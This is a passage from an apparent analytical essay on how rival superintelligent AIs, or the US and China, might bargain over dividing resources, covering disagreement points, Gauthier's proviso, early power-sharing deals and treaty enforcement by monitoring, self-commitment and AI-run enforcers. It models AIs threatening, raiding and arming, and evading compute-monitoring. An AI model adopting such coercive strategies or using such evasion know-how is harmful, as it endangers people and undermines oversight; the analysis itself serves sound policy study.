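Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units, a war would destroy 20 of them, and the AIs pay for weapons from separate funds. The formula requires b to be at least 0.2. When b is 0.2, each AI spends 5 units on arms and nets 45. An AI planning to attack would do best to buy 15 units of arms, which would give it a 75% chance of winning 80 units. It would also net 45 on average, so it gains nothing by attacking. Under Nash's rule, each AI would spend 20 units and net only 30, so the weakest workable norm cuts their arms spending by three quarters. If war would destroy only 2 units, b would have to be at least 0.72, and the norm would reduce arms spending much less.

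Even when the norm can hold, war is also an equilibrium of this model. If one AI expects the other to attack, it can't keep the peace alone. Having more rivals also makes it harder to prevent weapons from having any effect on the division.

Garfinkel and colleagues don't model where a norm comes from, but they mention history and the behavior of other countries as likely sources. They suggest that a norm against changing borders by force has reduced arming and wars since 1945. They also credit international institutions, which grew over the same period, so we can't tell from this history how much the norm achieved by itself. For example, France and Germany stopped arming against each other after the Second World War, but they also built common institutions that removed many of the things they might have fought over.

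Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, think a society is more likely to commit to giving weapons little weight if it is small and its members can punish one another over time. Two superintelligences that merge permanently would have no later dealings, so neither could punish the other. Such a norm would have to come from their earlier histories, or from a third party whose treatment of them depended on how they had bargained.

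An agent can also adopt a rule on its own by limiting what others gain from ignoring it. Diffractor builds on a suggestion by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose one AI considers an equal split of 100 units fair, and its rival demands 60. The first AI accepts with a probability just under five sixths, so the rival expects slightly less than the 50 it would have got by asking for half. If the rival sincerely holds a different idea of fairness, the two still reach a deal most of the time.

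This works much less well against severe threats. Suppose Alice considers the ROSE deal fair, while Bob demands 107.5 and would carry out his threat if she refused. To keep his expected payoff below 41, Alice must accept with a probability of at most about 8%. Her expected payoff is then about −94, much worse than the −27.5 she would get by giving in. Like outright refusal, the policy helps her only if it deters Bob from making the threat.

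## Baselines that leave out coercion

Under Nash's rule and under ROSE, an AI that builds weapons to win a war gets a larger share of the merger. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to derive morality from bargains among self-interested people, argues that the parties should start from a position that contains no gains from coercion, so such weapons should not increase the AI's share.

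Suppose two AIs can produce 100 units if they merge. Alone, the first would have 20 units and the second 40. The first AI is worse at producing but better at taking. If they raid each other, they use up 10 units on attack and defense and end up with 35 and 15. The first AI could also commit to carrying out a punishment if talks fail. It would then lose another 5 units and its rival another 25, leaving them with 30 and −10.

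| Disagreement point | Payoffs without a deal | Surplus | Shares if they split the surplus equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 20, 40 | 40 | 40, 60 |
| Raiding | 35, 15 | 50 | 60, 40 |
| Threat point | 30, −10 | 80 | 70, 30 |

Buchanan's social contract starts from the raiding row, and Nash's 1953 theory starts from the threat point. Gauthier rejected both starting points and started from the case where the parties don't interact. He also preferred a different division rule from Nash's, but the two rules give the same shares here.

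### What the Lockean proviso forbids

John Locke thought people could take land from the commons if they left "enough, and as good" for others. The philosopher Robert Nozick read this as a ban on making others worse off. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek, 1994) explains that Gauthier found this ban too strict, because people can sometimes avoid harming others only by harming themselves. Gauthier's Lockean proviso therefore forbids people to better their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. They may still worsen another's situation if they must do so to avoid worsening their own.

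"Better" and "worse" here mean better or worse than if the other party were absent. Without the second AI, the first would have 20 units. Raiding would give it 35 and cut the second AI from 40 to 15, so the proviso forbids raiding. The proviso also forbids the punishment, which is useful to the first AI only because it hurts the second.

The proviso does not require anyone to help. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, stresses Gauthier's distinction between worsening someone's situation and failing to improve it. If the second AI keeps all 40 of its units, the first still has the 20 it would have had alone.

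Gauthier also accepted unequal starting points. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) recounts his example of sixteen castaways, each alone on an island. The castaways are strong or weak, clever or stupid, energetic or lazy, and their islands are rich or poor, in every combination. Gauthier thought the lucky ones owed the others nothing, and that anyone who lived off another castaway's work would be a parasite. The parties to a bargain start as if each had been alone on such an island.

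A party that has already taken something can still satisfy the proviso by paying full compensation, which is enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the taker had been absent. This amount may be less than the market price. An AI that had raided its rival would have to compensate the rival for its loss before the two began to bargain.

### Why a predator might accept it

In Gauthier's account, a predator has a reason to follow the proviso only if it expects to gain from cooperation and if others would otherwise refuse to cooperate with it.

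Torek sets out Gauthier's case against Buchanan's starting point. Suppose the two AIs agree on 60 units for the first and 40 for the second, based on what raiding would bring, and then stop raiding. The second AI now has reason to demand the 60 units it would have had under the proviso. The first can threaten to resume raiding, but that would bring it only 35 units, and the new terms offer it 40. Gauthier concluded that the threat is unreal. Rewarding a former raider would also encourage others to raid before they bargain.

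The threat is not credible in this example because the first AI would get 40 units by accepting the deal and only 35 by raiding. If raiding brought it 45, it would rather raid, and the second AI would have to take the threat seriously. Gauthier allowed for such cases. As Uzan-Milofsky points out, *Morals by Agreement* subordinates the proviso to mutual benefit, so the proviso constrains the starting position only as far as everyone can still gain by cooperating. A strong enough predator can therefore get more than the proviso would give it.

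The argument also fits a society better than a merger. People in a society can stop complying with an agreement if they resent its terms, but a completed merger is permanent, so the second AI has to object before the merger is complete.

Gauthier thought that rational agents would hold out for a fair share, because an agent that accepts any deal better than nothing invites others to demand nearly everything. Holding out, like refusing threats, works only if others can tell fairly reliably that the agent will do it.

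The philosophers Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a problem with this when there are many agents. Every agent benefits when others refuse unfair deals, because their refusals discourage greedy demands. But each does better by accepting such deals itself, since it then has more partners. If all of them reason this way, nobody refuses. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, tried to fix this by proposing that agents also refuse to deal with anyone who accepts unfair terms, with anyone who deals with those agents, and so on. An agent that accepts one unfair deal then loses its fair ones. Two AIs with no other possible partners don't have the original problem, because neither can rely on others to refuse.

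A different objection, from Uzan-Milofsky, is that the argument assumes part of what it needs to prove. In one of Gauthier's examples, two people fish in the same river, and the one upstream dumps waste that harms the one downstream. To show that the upstream fisher should stop or pay compensation, Gauthier appeals to a principle that cooperation must benefit people in proportion to what they contribute. That principle comes from Gauthier's division rule, which takes its starting point from the proviso. A predator that hasn't accepted the proviso has no reason yet to accept a rule that depends on it.

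### Choosing a disagreement point or discovering it

The game theorist Ken Binmore doubted that a theorist can select a starting point at all. In *Social Contract II* (1988), he argued that the circumstances of the bargain should make the starting point inevitable.

Gauthier dismissed Nash's threat point because nobody would choose to carry out such threats, which makes them idle. Binmore replied that rational bargainers always settle, so what would happen if they didn't is always hypothetical. It still affects the terms they settle on. If a fallback were irrelevant just because it never happens, the no-interaction baseline would be irrelevant too. Binmore also rejected Nash's threat game for this purpose, but because it assumes that the players can bind themselves to their threats and doesn't explain what would hold them to it.

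Binmore's own answer depends on what the parties get while they are still bargaining. In a wage dispute, the exit point is what the workers and the firm would get if one side left the talks for good and took its best alternative. The impasse point is what they get until they agree or leave, for example during a strike. If the two sides alternate offers and lose only time by delaying, the impasse point is the disagreement point. The exit point matters only if a side would get more by leaving than by accepting the resulting deal, and then that side gets just enough to make it stay.

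For the two AIs, this can produce Gauthier's division without any moral rule. If they leave each other alone during the talks, the impasse point is 20 and 40, and they settle on 40 and 60. The option to break off and raid is worth 35 to the first AI, which is less than the 40 it gets by settling, so the option doesn't affect the division. If it were worth 45, they would settle on 45 and 55. But if they raid each other during the talks, the impasse point is 35 and 15 and they settle on 60 and 40, so the first AI has a reason to raid while it negotiates. The result also changes if the talks could collapse for good at any moment, as in the haggling model that Treutlein reviews, because the parties then bargain from what each would get after a collapse.

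Failing to agree is also different from never having met. If the first AI had never existed, the second would not need defenses. If they meet and the talks fail, each has a neighbor that might attack, and must guard against it even if no attack ever comes. Suppose defense takes 5 units from the first AI and 15 from the second, because the first is the better raider, leaving them with 15 and 25. The shares in a deal would then be 45 and 55. The first AI would gain 5 units from its ability to raid, without having raided or threatened anyone. Gauthier's baseline excludes this gain, but only by using a situation neither AI can return to.

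It isn't obvious why terms based on such a situation should bind anyone. The fact that people would agree to something in imaginary circumstances gives them no reason to do it now. Gauthier later answered that following the terms people would have agreed to brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That may persuade people who value voluntary association, but an AI that wants only paperclips has no reason to care. The two AIs do make a real agreement when they merge, but they have no reason to measure their gains from an imaginary past instead of from the future each would face without a deal.

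Gauthier's theory assigns the parties rights before the bargaining starts, even though it is meant to base morals on agreement. Lehning would have preferred the parties to agree on this baseline as well, and suggests two agreements, one to settle everyone's rights and another to divide the surplus. But two AIs that negotiated over their rights would need a disagreement point for those talks too, and the stronger one would want it to be war. Lehning also notes that Gauthier lets people enter the bargain with unequal talents but assumes they are equally good at bargaining, whereas one AI could easily be a better negotiator than another.

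### Fairness as a coordination problem

Parties may settle on a baseline simply because they need to agree on some standard. Koons treats fairness as this kind of coordination problem. Suppose two people can each insist on either of two standards and refuse any deal that doesn't meet it. They get 3 and 2 if both insist on the first standard, 2 and 3 if both insist on the second, and nothing if they insist on different ones. Either standard would work, so they may choose by custom or simplicity, just as two people who forgot to arrange a meeting place in New York might both go to Times Square at noon.

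Koons considers an argument for Gauthier's baseline. If people bargain from what they could get through predation, they have an incentive to spend wastefully on arms. In Koons's example, they end up with 2 each, compared with 3 each under Gauthier's baseline, so rational people would choose Gauthier's.

But the parties could also bargain from a hypothetical conflict, as parties that count potential power do. Koons's version leaves out all investment in attack or defense and counts only natural abilities and weaknesses. Nobody could then gain by arming, yet stronger people would still get more. Koons concludes that the waste caused by predation doesn't justify Gauthier's baseline, because it gives people a reason to disregard weapons but not strength. Natural strength is harder to identify in an AI, which may be able to redesign its own abilities.

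Weak parties can sometimes protect themselves by joining forces. Koons imagines a strong but unproductive person living with two people who are weak but productive. If bargaining with conflict as the baseline would leave those two worse off than if the strong person didn't exist, they could unite and lock that person up. So no one can expect terms that leave the others worse off than they would be if that person didn't exist. Koons argues that this limit makes the choice of baseline matter less as a society grows. The limit doesn't apply when two AIs meet alone, because neither has anyone to join forces with.

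Alliances can also make the outcome less fair. In another of Koons's examples, three people who bargain separately get 2 each. If two of them first commit to acting together, they can bargain from what they would achieve as a pair, and they get 3 each while the third gets 1.5. Among several AIs, the first two to merge could have the same advantage over a third.

### Boundaries as a source of baselines

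Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, looks for a baseline in the boundaries that already exist between agents. A boundary is something that divides a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Critch thinks standard theories of utility and bargaining overlook boundaries, and that they could help determine the disagreement point.

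A fixed disagreement point only makes sense if something protects it. What people get outside a negotiation can depend on what they do during it. If someone makes a threat during a business meeting, for instance, the other person might call the police instead of going home. But people can usually go home after a failed deal and carry on with their lives, and this is a natural disagreement point because strong walls and social norms protect their homes.

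To find such a point, Critch asks whether a strong physical boundary separates the agents. If the boundary is weak, a social convention may still protect it. If there is no convention, Critch asks whether the agents would have agreed, before they knew their own positions, to respect each other's boundaries. If so, they may have reason to act as if they had agreed.

These tests can give quite different baselines. A strong physical boundary protects an AI whatever its rival thinks, but the boundary's strength depends partly on the resources the AI has put into defense. A convention needs other parties to uphold it. An agreement that the agents would have made is hypothetical, so it faces the same objection as Gauthier's bargain. Critch offers the proposal as a research idea and doesn't derive a division from it.

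Boundaries can also fail one at a time. In a comment on Critch's post, Vladimir Nesov suggested that agents whose talks break down might escalate the conflict, retreat behind tighter boundaries and bargain again from there. For example, two AIs that failed to agree about a galaxy might fight over its outer stars and then negotiate from the regions each still held. Each would want to know in advance how well it would do at the next stage, so fighting strength would again affect the bargain.

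A baseline that protects only territory does not rule out threats that a rival can carry out within its own borders. If an AI cares about suffering anywhere, its rival could demand payment for not creating suffering there. Gauthier's proviso would forbid this, because the rival would gain by making the other AI's situation worse. But the proviso would allow it if the rival wanted suffering for its own sake and would have created just as much even if the other AI did not exist.

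### Rivals that grew up together

The baseline of 20 and 40 assumes that each AI could have existed without the other. This is reasonable for Alexander's two AIs, which come from different galaxies. "No interaction" is much harder to define for two AIs from the same planet, which may have learned from the same data, run on chips from the same factories and used ideas from each other's developers.

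Suppose the second AI now has 40 units, but we want to know what it would have had if the first had never existed. It might have 60 if it had also received the chips that went to the first AI. It might have only 10 if its developers had depended on a method that the first AI's developers invented. With the first AI's own baseline still at 20, the first and second AIs would get 30 and 70 if the second's baseline is 60, and 55 and 45 if it is 10. Both baselines follow Gauthier's instruction to imagine the other party absent.

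Each AI could instead imagine the other vanishing just before the talks, with everything else left in place. That avoids rewriting their history, but it lets each keep whatever it took from the other earlier. They would have to correct for past theft separately and choose how far back to look.

The philosopher John Rawls rejected this kind of calculation for human societies. As Lehning reports, Rawls thought it made no sense to ask how much better off people are than if they had never belonged to their society. People's talents are useful only because they cooperate with others, so there is no separate amount that each would have produced alone. The objection is weaker for two AIs that could run their own factories today, but it still applies to everything they needed to reach that point.

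### What counts as making a rival worse off

Defense is usually compatible with the proviso. If the second AI builds a wall around its 40 units, the first can no longer steal them, but it couldn't have stolen them if the second AI hadn't existed. So the wall fails to better the first AI's situation but doesn't worsen it.

An attack in self-defense is harder to judge, because the proviso allows a party to harm another when that is the only way to avoid a loss of its own. An AI that expects an attack could use this exception to justify striking first. If two AIs each sincerely expect the other to attack, either could start a war without believing it had broken the rule.

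Competition often leaves a rival worse off than it would have been alone. If the first AI buys chips to use, the price rises and the second AI can afford fewer. The proviso permits this harm as a side effect, because the first AI doesn't gain from the second's presence and would have paid less for the same chips without it. If the first AI instead buys chips it can't use, just to weaken the second before they negotiate, its gain depends on the second AI being there. The proviso forbids that purchase, even though it may look exactly like the permitted one.

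Torek notes that in Gauthier's river example, an upstream fisher's pollution need not violate the proviso if the fisher has no other dealings with the person downstream, because the fisher would dump the same waste if nobody lived there. Once the two start to cooperate, however, the pollution can become a violation, and Gauthier expects the polluter to bear the cost. Two AIs might therefore owe each other compensation for the harmful side effects of their growth only once they expect to merge. An AI that wanted to avoid paying would have a reason to delay the talks.

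The no-interaction baseline works less well for unclaimed resources. Suppose both AIs want the same 100 units of matter, which nobody owns. Either AI could have had all of it if the other were absent, so the baseline is 100 units for each, and no deal can give both of them that much. The formula still gives each AI 50 units, but it now divides a shortfall of 100 units instead of a surplus.

The proviso doesn't clearly favor whoever gets to the resources first, either. Torek considers Buchanan's example of goods that fall from the sky onto two people. Gauthier assumed that each would keep what fell on them. But if one of them had been absent, the other could have picked up that person's portion from the ground. Taking it therefore leaves the taker no better off than in the other's absence, so the proviso allows it. Similarly, if one farmer occupies the best land, another who would otherwise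 have farmed it may take enough of the crop to make up for farming worse land.

Gauthier also tried to justify exclusive ownership by comparing it with common use instead of with the owner's absence. Several families use an island in common, and Eve, the head of one of them, wants a plot for her family alone. If nobody else can take her crops, Eve can farm more intensively and live on less land. She gives up her right to use the rest of the island, so the others may also have more than before, and they can trade with her. Torek objects that these benefits depend on the others keeping off Eve's plot, and that Gauthier was supposed to prove they have a duty to do so.

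Even if the argument works, it doesn't determine who gets to make the claim. Suppose two AIs use 100 units of matter in common, and each gets only 30 units of value from it because neither can make long-term plans. If one claims 60 units and leaves 40 for the other, and each can then use its part fully, both are better off. The claim passes Gauthier's test, but so would the same claim by the other AI. Whichever acts first gets 20 units more than its rival, so both have a reason to hurry.

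## Merging before anyone knows who is stronger

Two AIs could agree to divide unowned matter before either knows which would reach it first, rather than race to claim it. Each would give up the chance of taking everything but avoid the risk of ending up with almost nothing. If the shares were binding, neither would gain by arming afterwards.

Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument about AI projects in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom wanted collaboration to start while nobody knew who would benefit most from it, but expected this to be hard because few people yet saw that it mattered. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, compared such an agreement to insurance. They wrote that most people would rather have certain control over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of controlling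 ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to states, arguing that the United States or China would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, though, it no longer has an incentive to share.

These works call the situation a veil of ignorance, after John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. The United States and China know much more than the people Rawls imagined. They know who they are and have some idea of the odds, so strength can still affect the terms.

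### What each side would accept

Forethought built a simple model of such a deal. The United States and China agree that exactly one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that the United States will be the one with probability p. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so multiplying its resources by ten always adds one unit of utility. Without a deal, the United States expects a utility of

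p · log₁₀(10,000) + (1 − p) · log₁₀(1) = 4p,

and China expects 4(1 − p).

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that a party values just as much. Here it is 10⁴ᵖ units for the United States and 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾ for China. At even odds both amounts are 100 units, so each side would accept any guarantee above 100, even though the gamble pays about 5,000 on average. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both sides have received their certainty equivalents:

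S(p) = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾.

| Odds (US : China) | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90 : 10 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95 : 5 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99 : 1 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

Some deal is possible unless one side is certain to win, but it becomes very lopsided as one side's victory becomes nearly certain. An even split suits both sides as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

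The two sides don't have to agree exactly on the odds. Even if each were 90% sure it would win, both would still prefer 5,000 units to the gamble. If each were 95% sure, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and no deal could satisfy both.

The size of the surplus depends heavily on how much the loser keeps. If the winner took 9,000 units and left the loser 1,000, the certainty equivalents at even odds would be 3,000 each and the surplus would fall from 98% to 40%. A state that expects to keep much of its wealth after a defeat has less reason to insure against one.

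### Signing now or waiting

Forethought also proved that the expected surplus shrinks with delay. The proof combines two facts. If both sides update rationally on the same evidence, they can't expect the odds to drift in a particular direction, because they would already have adjusted for that. The average of tomorrow's possible odds is therefore today's odds. The second fact concerns the shape of the surplus curve. Its second derivative,

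S″(p) = −16(ln 10)² (10⁴ᵖ + 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾),

is always negative, so the curve bends downward everywhere. News that moves the odds one way then costs more surplus than equally large news the other way could add. It follows, by a result called Jensen's inequality, that the average surplus after the news can't exceed the surplus before it.

Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and news will soon change this to 65% or 95%, with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 units today. After the news it will be 9,577 or 3,688, an average of 6,633.

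The leader may still want to wait. If each side receives its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus, the United States gets 5,789 units by signing today. If it waits for the news, it gets either 5,187 or 8,154, an average of 6,670. Forethought responds that China can offer better terms for signing now, drawn from the surplus that delay would destroy.

The answer is right, but the fall in the expected surplus overstates the gain from signing today. In this example, waiting exposes both sides to risk about the terms but destroys no resources, since a later deal would divide the same 10,000 units. With logarithmic utility, the United States values waiting as much as 6,503 guaranteed units, and China values it as much as 2,981. These add up to 9,484, so signing today saves the equivalent of 516 units, much less than the 1,776 by which the expected surplus falls. Any deal today that gives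 the United States between 6,503 and 7,019 units leaves both better off than waiting.

Whether the leader wants to wait depends on the division rule. With logarithmic utilities, Nash's rule no longer amounts to splitting the surplus equally.

| US chance of winning | US units if the surplus is split equally | US units under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 65% | 5,187 | 6,410 |
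| 80% | 5,789 | 7,848 |
| 95% | 8,154 | 9,378 |

Under Nash's rule the United States gets 7,848 units by signing today. Waiting would bring it 6,410 or 9,378, a gamble it values at 7,753. It would sign now without any extra payment, because its share already follows the odds closely and waiting only adds risk.

### Parties that don't mind risk

Most of the gain in Forethought's model comes from risk aversion. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible is risk-neutral, so it values a 50% chance of 10,000 units at 5,000 units. If its rival is also risk-neutral, their certainty equivalents add up to the whole stock at any odds, so sharing risk creates no surplus that delay could shrink.

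Two such AIs can still gain by avoiding a war, or by merging early enough to avoid an arms race they both foresee. But these gains don't depend on ignorance about who would win. If a war would destroy 2,000 of the 10,000 units, the surplus from avoiding it is 2,000 whether the odds of winning are 50:50 or 99:1. The AIs should still merge before they spend anything on weapons, but they can still gain by merging after they learn who is stronger.

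A bargain between a party that fears risk and one that doesn't can be very unequal. If both were equally likely to win, an AI with linear utility would demand at least 5,000 units, while a state with logarithmic utility would settle for anything above 100. Nash's rule would give the AI about 8,620 units and the state about 1,380. The state still gains from the deal, but its fear of losing everything weakens its position much as a military disadvantage would.

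Bostrom and colleagues think that returns to wealth diminish rapidly for most actors, and that returns to power do too for typical individuals. This seems plausible for people who mainly want comfortable and secure lives, but less so for people who want to fill the universe with as much of something good as possible. It would be a strange assumption about Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs. The case for merging early is therefore stronger for governments that still answer to ordinary people than for the superintelligences in the original value handshake.

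### Arming before the deal and after it

If the terms of an early deal depend on each side's odds of winning when it is signed, both sides have a reason to arm first. Under Nash's rule, raising the American chance of winning from 50% to 65% increases the American share by 1,410 units. If the two sides split the surplus equally, the same improvement adds only 187 units, because both sides' certainty equivalents are tiny near even odds. Two rivals that expect to bargain under Nash's rule next year may therefore arm this year, when they might otherwise have waited.

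They could avoid this by expecting an even split whatever their odds of winning. Neither side would then gain from moderately improving its position. But a side that could raise its chance of winning above about 92% would still have a reason to, because it could then credibly refuse half. As with equal sacrifice, both sides would also have to expect this rule before either gained a lead.

Signing the deal removes the reason to arm only if the shares are final. In the earlier example of two AIs that dispute 100 units, weapons that raised one AI's chance of victory from 60% to 70% gained it 8 units. If there is an even chance that the AIs will reopen their deal and bargain again from the odds at that time, the same weapons are worth 4 units. Building them is still worthwhile if it takes fewer than 4 units.

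The parties might plan to reopen the deal. Forethought considers an agreement that covers only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with new talks near the end of that period. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would prove. A limited term makes signing less risky, and may have made that treaty possible. But if the new terms will reflect each side's strength when the first deal expires, both sides have a reason to race before then, which may cause the first deal to break down. A sequence of short deals also provides much less insurance, because a side that falls behind in the first period gets worse terms in every later one.

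### Holding the winner to its promise

Suppose the two sides have agreed on 5,000 units each, and one then finds that it could take everything. It no longer has the uncertainty that led it to sign. If its utility is logarithmic, it will still keep the agreement as long as cheating has more than about a 7.5% chance of leaving it with a single unit, whereas if its utility is linear, that chance has to exceed 50%. Risk-averse parties therefore gain more from an early deal and are also easier to hold to one.

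Forethought's first proposal for enforcement is balanced growth. The two sides expand in step, watch each other, and retaliate against small violations before either has a decisive lead. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing, no single violation can settle the contest, and both care enough about the future. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and inspections to monitor compliance with their nuclear arms treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses, which kept both countries vulnerable to retaliation and made cheating less attractive.

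*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such a balance could last. Two countries pause their most advanced AI research while their computing power continues to grow. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed research at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waited until month 24, the visible gap would be the same, but its larger stock of chips would let it catch up in 5.7 months. The leader would have that long to discover the program and respond.

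If the countries monitor each other with intensity m, they discover a secret program within w months with probability 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. With Gan's illustrative values for cooperating, cheating and racing, monitoring deters cheating only if m is at least 0.383/w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m and the pause raises it by 1.5, so neither will accept an m above about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the loss from monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. When monitoring is just strong enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

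Close rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the pause can't hold in Gan's example. If the two countries are equally advanced, a secret program takes the lead at once. A pause can then work only if a country needs a lead of at least 6.9 months to do anything decisive.

This complicates Forethought's argument, because the near-even odds that make a deal most valuable may also make it hardest to enforce. The conflict is only partial, since equal capabilities and equal prospects can have different effects. If Gan keeps the six-month gap but assumes that the leader would win 60% of control in an open race instead of half, the pause can no longer be supported after month 2.9. A larger gain from cooperation would also justify more monitoring, and the insurance value in Forethought's model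 could provide that gain. But both sides have to gain enough, and a leader that expects to win anyway gains less.

Forethought's second proposal is self-commitment. Each side could put an AI system in charge of retaliation, and the system would respond to cheating even when this no longer benefited anyone. Each side could also install a system that would damage that side's own resources if it broke the deal. In the example with 5,000 units each, a system certain to destroy more than half of what a cheater ended up with would deter even a party with linear utility. But each side would have to inspect the other's system, and a state that can hide a weapons program might also be able to hide a switch that turns the system off.

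The third proposal is for the parties to build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military controlled by AI systems bound to the treaty. Human versions of this have failed partly because a force strong enough to police great powers would also be the best thing to capture. Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI systems could resist capture and that both sides could verify the systems' goals. The parties could also merge functions gradually, as European Union members did with trade policy and then, in many cases, their currencies.

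*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more modest joint enforcer, a secure processor on each AI chip that would enforce agreed rules about how the chip is used. In the basic design, every member of a small group of major states or blocs has to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after perhaps three months, and a chip without a valid version locks itself. A majority of the group can extend the current version if the members can't agree on a new one.

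Without the extension, a state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign the next version. If the United States and China were the only members, either could still block an extension, because a majority of two is two. But if one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centers. The report suggests that the signing devices could keep a record that makes conflicting signatures impossible, but leaves the details to further research. It also predicts that major states will insist on a veto unless they are very uncertain about which of them would be outvoted. So uncertainty about the future could help the parties agree on an enforcer as well as on shares.

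A completed value handshake goes further than any of these devices, because it leaves no separate party to cheat. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of Forethought's paper, one reader proposed that the United States and China jointly build a single superintelligence that aims at "the good". The reader thought this was almost as feasible as sharing resources, which might need a jointly built AI for enforcement anyway. Another reader noted that the proposal was essentially a value handshake. The difficult period is construction, when each side still has its own laboratories and can abandon the project if it pulls ahead.

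### Agreeing before anyone has thought it through

Parties to an early deal make permanent decisions when they know least about what they are deciding. A party that turns out to be the stronger side may regret the deal, but that is no objection to signing, just as a homeowner whose house never burns down was not wrong to buy insurance. The more serious worry is that the parties will later see that they reasoned badly even given what they knew. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and had no experience of stock markets, so they sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

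Forethought suggests several safeguards, mainly for private deals. Parties might have to show that they understand what they are signing. They could let a future AI model cancel the deal if it judged the terms foolish given what anyone could have known at the time. Society could cap the share of future resources anyone may commit, for example at 10%, or restrict how people use what they gain, for example by forbidding weapons.

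In a deal between rivals, some of these safeguards would restore the incentive to arm. If the two sides can settle only 10% of future resources, they still have to contest the other 90%. A right to cancel is a form of renegotiation, and whichever side has become stronger will want to use it. The right is safer if the judge ignores the parties' current strength, and safer still if canceling leads to an equal split instead of new bargaining. After a completed merger, there may be nobody left to ask for a cancellation, so the parties would have to build into the successor a right to revise its goals.

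Another commenter on Forethought's argument would prefer that the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when such a moratorium would serve a state's interest, and finds that it can if the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy. A moratorium would give both sides time to reflect and might keep either from pulling ahead, which would preserve the surplus from a later deal. But it would face the problem in Gan's model, where growing computing power makes a secret program more dangerous each month.

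The AI researcher Paul Christiano has looked for ways to give people time to think while the competition continues. Two people might want to reach a careful agreement before they know which of them will have more power, but if they talk slowly and compete quickly, it may become obvious who will win before they finish. They could quickly make a minimal agreement to avoid all news of the competition until they had settled on terms. Or they could agree to divide the resources long afterwards, according to a detailed prediction of what they would have chosen if they had never learned who won. The winner could also simulate the loser as though the loser had won. If the simulation were good enough, the winner couldn't rule out being in a simulation too, and would have to negotiate with that in mind.

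On LessWrong, a commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggested that some agents may not need to agree on anything in advance, because they could work out later what they would have agreed to and compensate whoever lost. This would be like an insurer paying people whose houses had burned down even though they never bought a policy. The commenter would accept early power-sharing deals as long as this arrangement replaced them if it worked, but saw no guarantee that every agent would be capable of it in time. A paperclip AI that had won the universe would also need a reason to compensate the losers. An updateless agent might have one, but if its utility had always been linear, it would have had no use for the insurance.

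## Would the stronger party accept less than it could win by fighting?

An AI that already knows it is stronger has no reason to insure against being the weaker party. Under a baseline that ignores strength, such as Gauthier's, it may get less than its war payoff, in which case it can refuse the deal. Starting from the war payoffs avoids this problem but gives both sides a reason to arm.

A position between the two, the limit rule, treats war as Binmore treats the exit point. The parties start with the deal they would make if nobody could fight, and change it only if one of them would rather fight than accept it.

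Suppose two AIs have 100 units to divide and would split them equally if neither could fight. A war would leave the first with 30 units and the second with 10. The first AI then develops weapons that would let it win faster and with less damage, so a war would now leave it with 55 units.

| War payoffs | Splitting the surplus | Limit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 10 | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| 55, 10 | 72.5, 27.5 | 55, 45 |

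In the top row, both AIs prefer 50 units to a war, so the war payoffs don't affect the split under the limit rule. In the bottom row, the first AI would refuse 50, and the rule gives it just enough to avoid a war. The new weapons gain it 5 units under this rule, compared with 12.5 if the two split the surplus. In both rows, the ROSE value gives the same shares as splitting the surplus.

However, the limit rule strengthens the incentive to arm in some cases. Raising the war payoff from 30 to 50 gains the first AI nothing, but above 50, each extra unit of war payoff gains it a full unit, twice as much as under Nash's rule. An AI already close to the limit therefore has a stronger reason to arm than it would under Nash's rule.

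### Options that nobody would take

The limit rule rests on the outside-option principle, under which a party's best alternative affects a deal only if the party would take it. Suppose two AIs expect to split the gains equally, with 50 units each. The first would get 30 from war, but it demands 60 and threatens to fight. Its rival can ignore the threat, because the first AI would give up 50 units to get 30. If the first AI's war payoff were 55, the threat would be believable, but the rival would still need to offer only 55.

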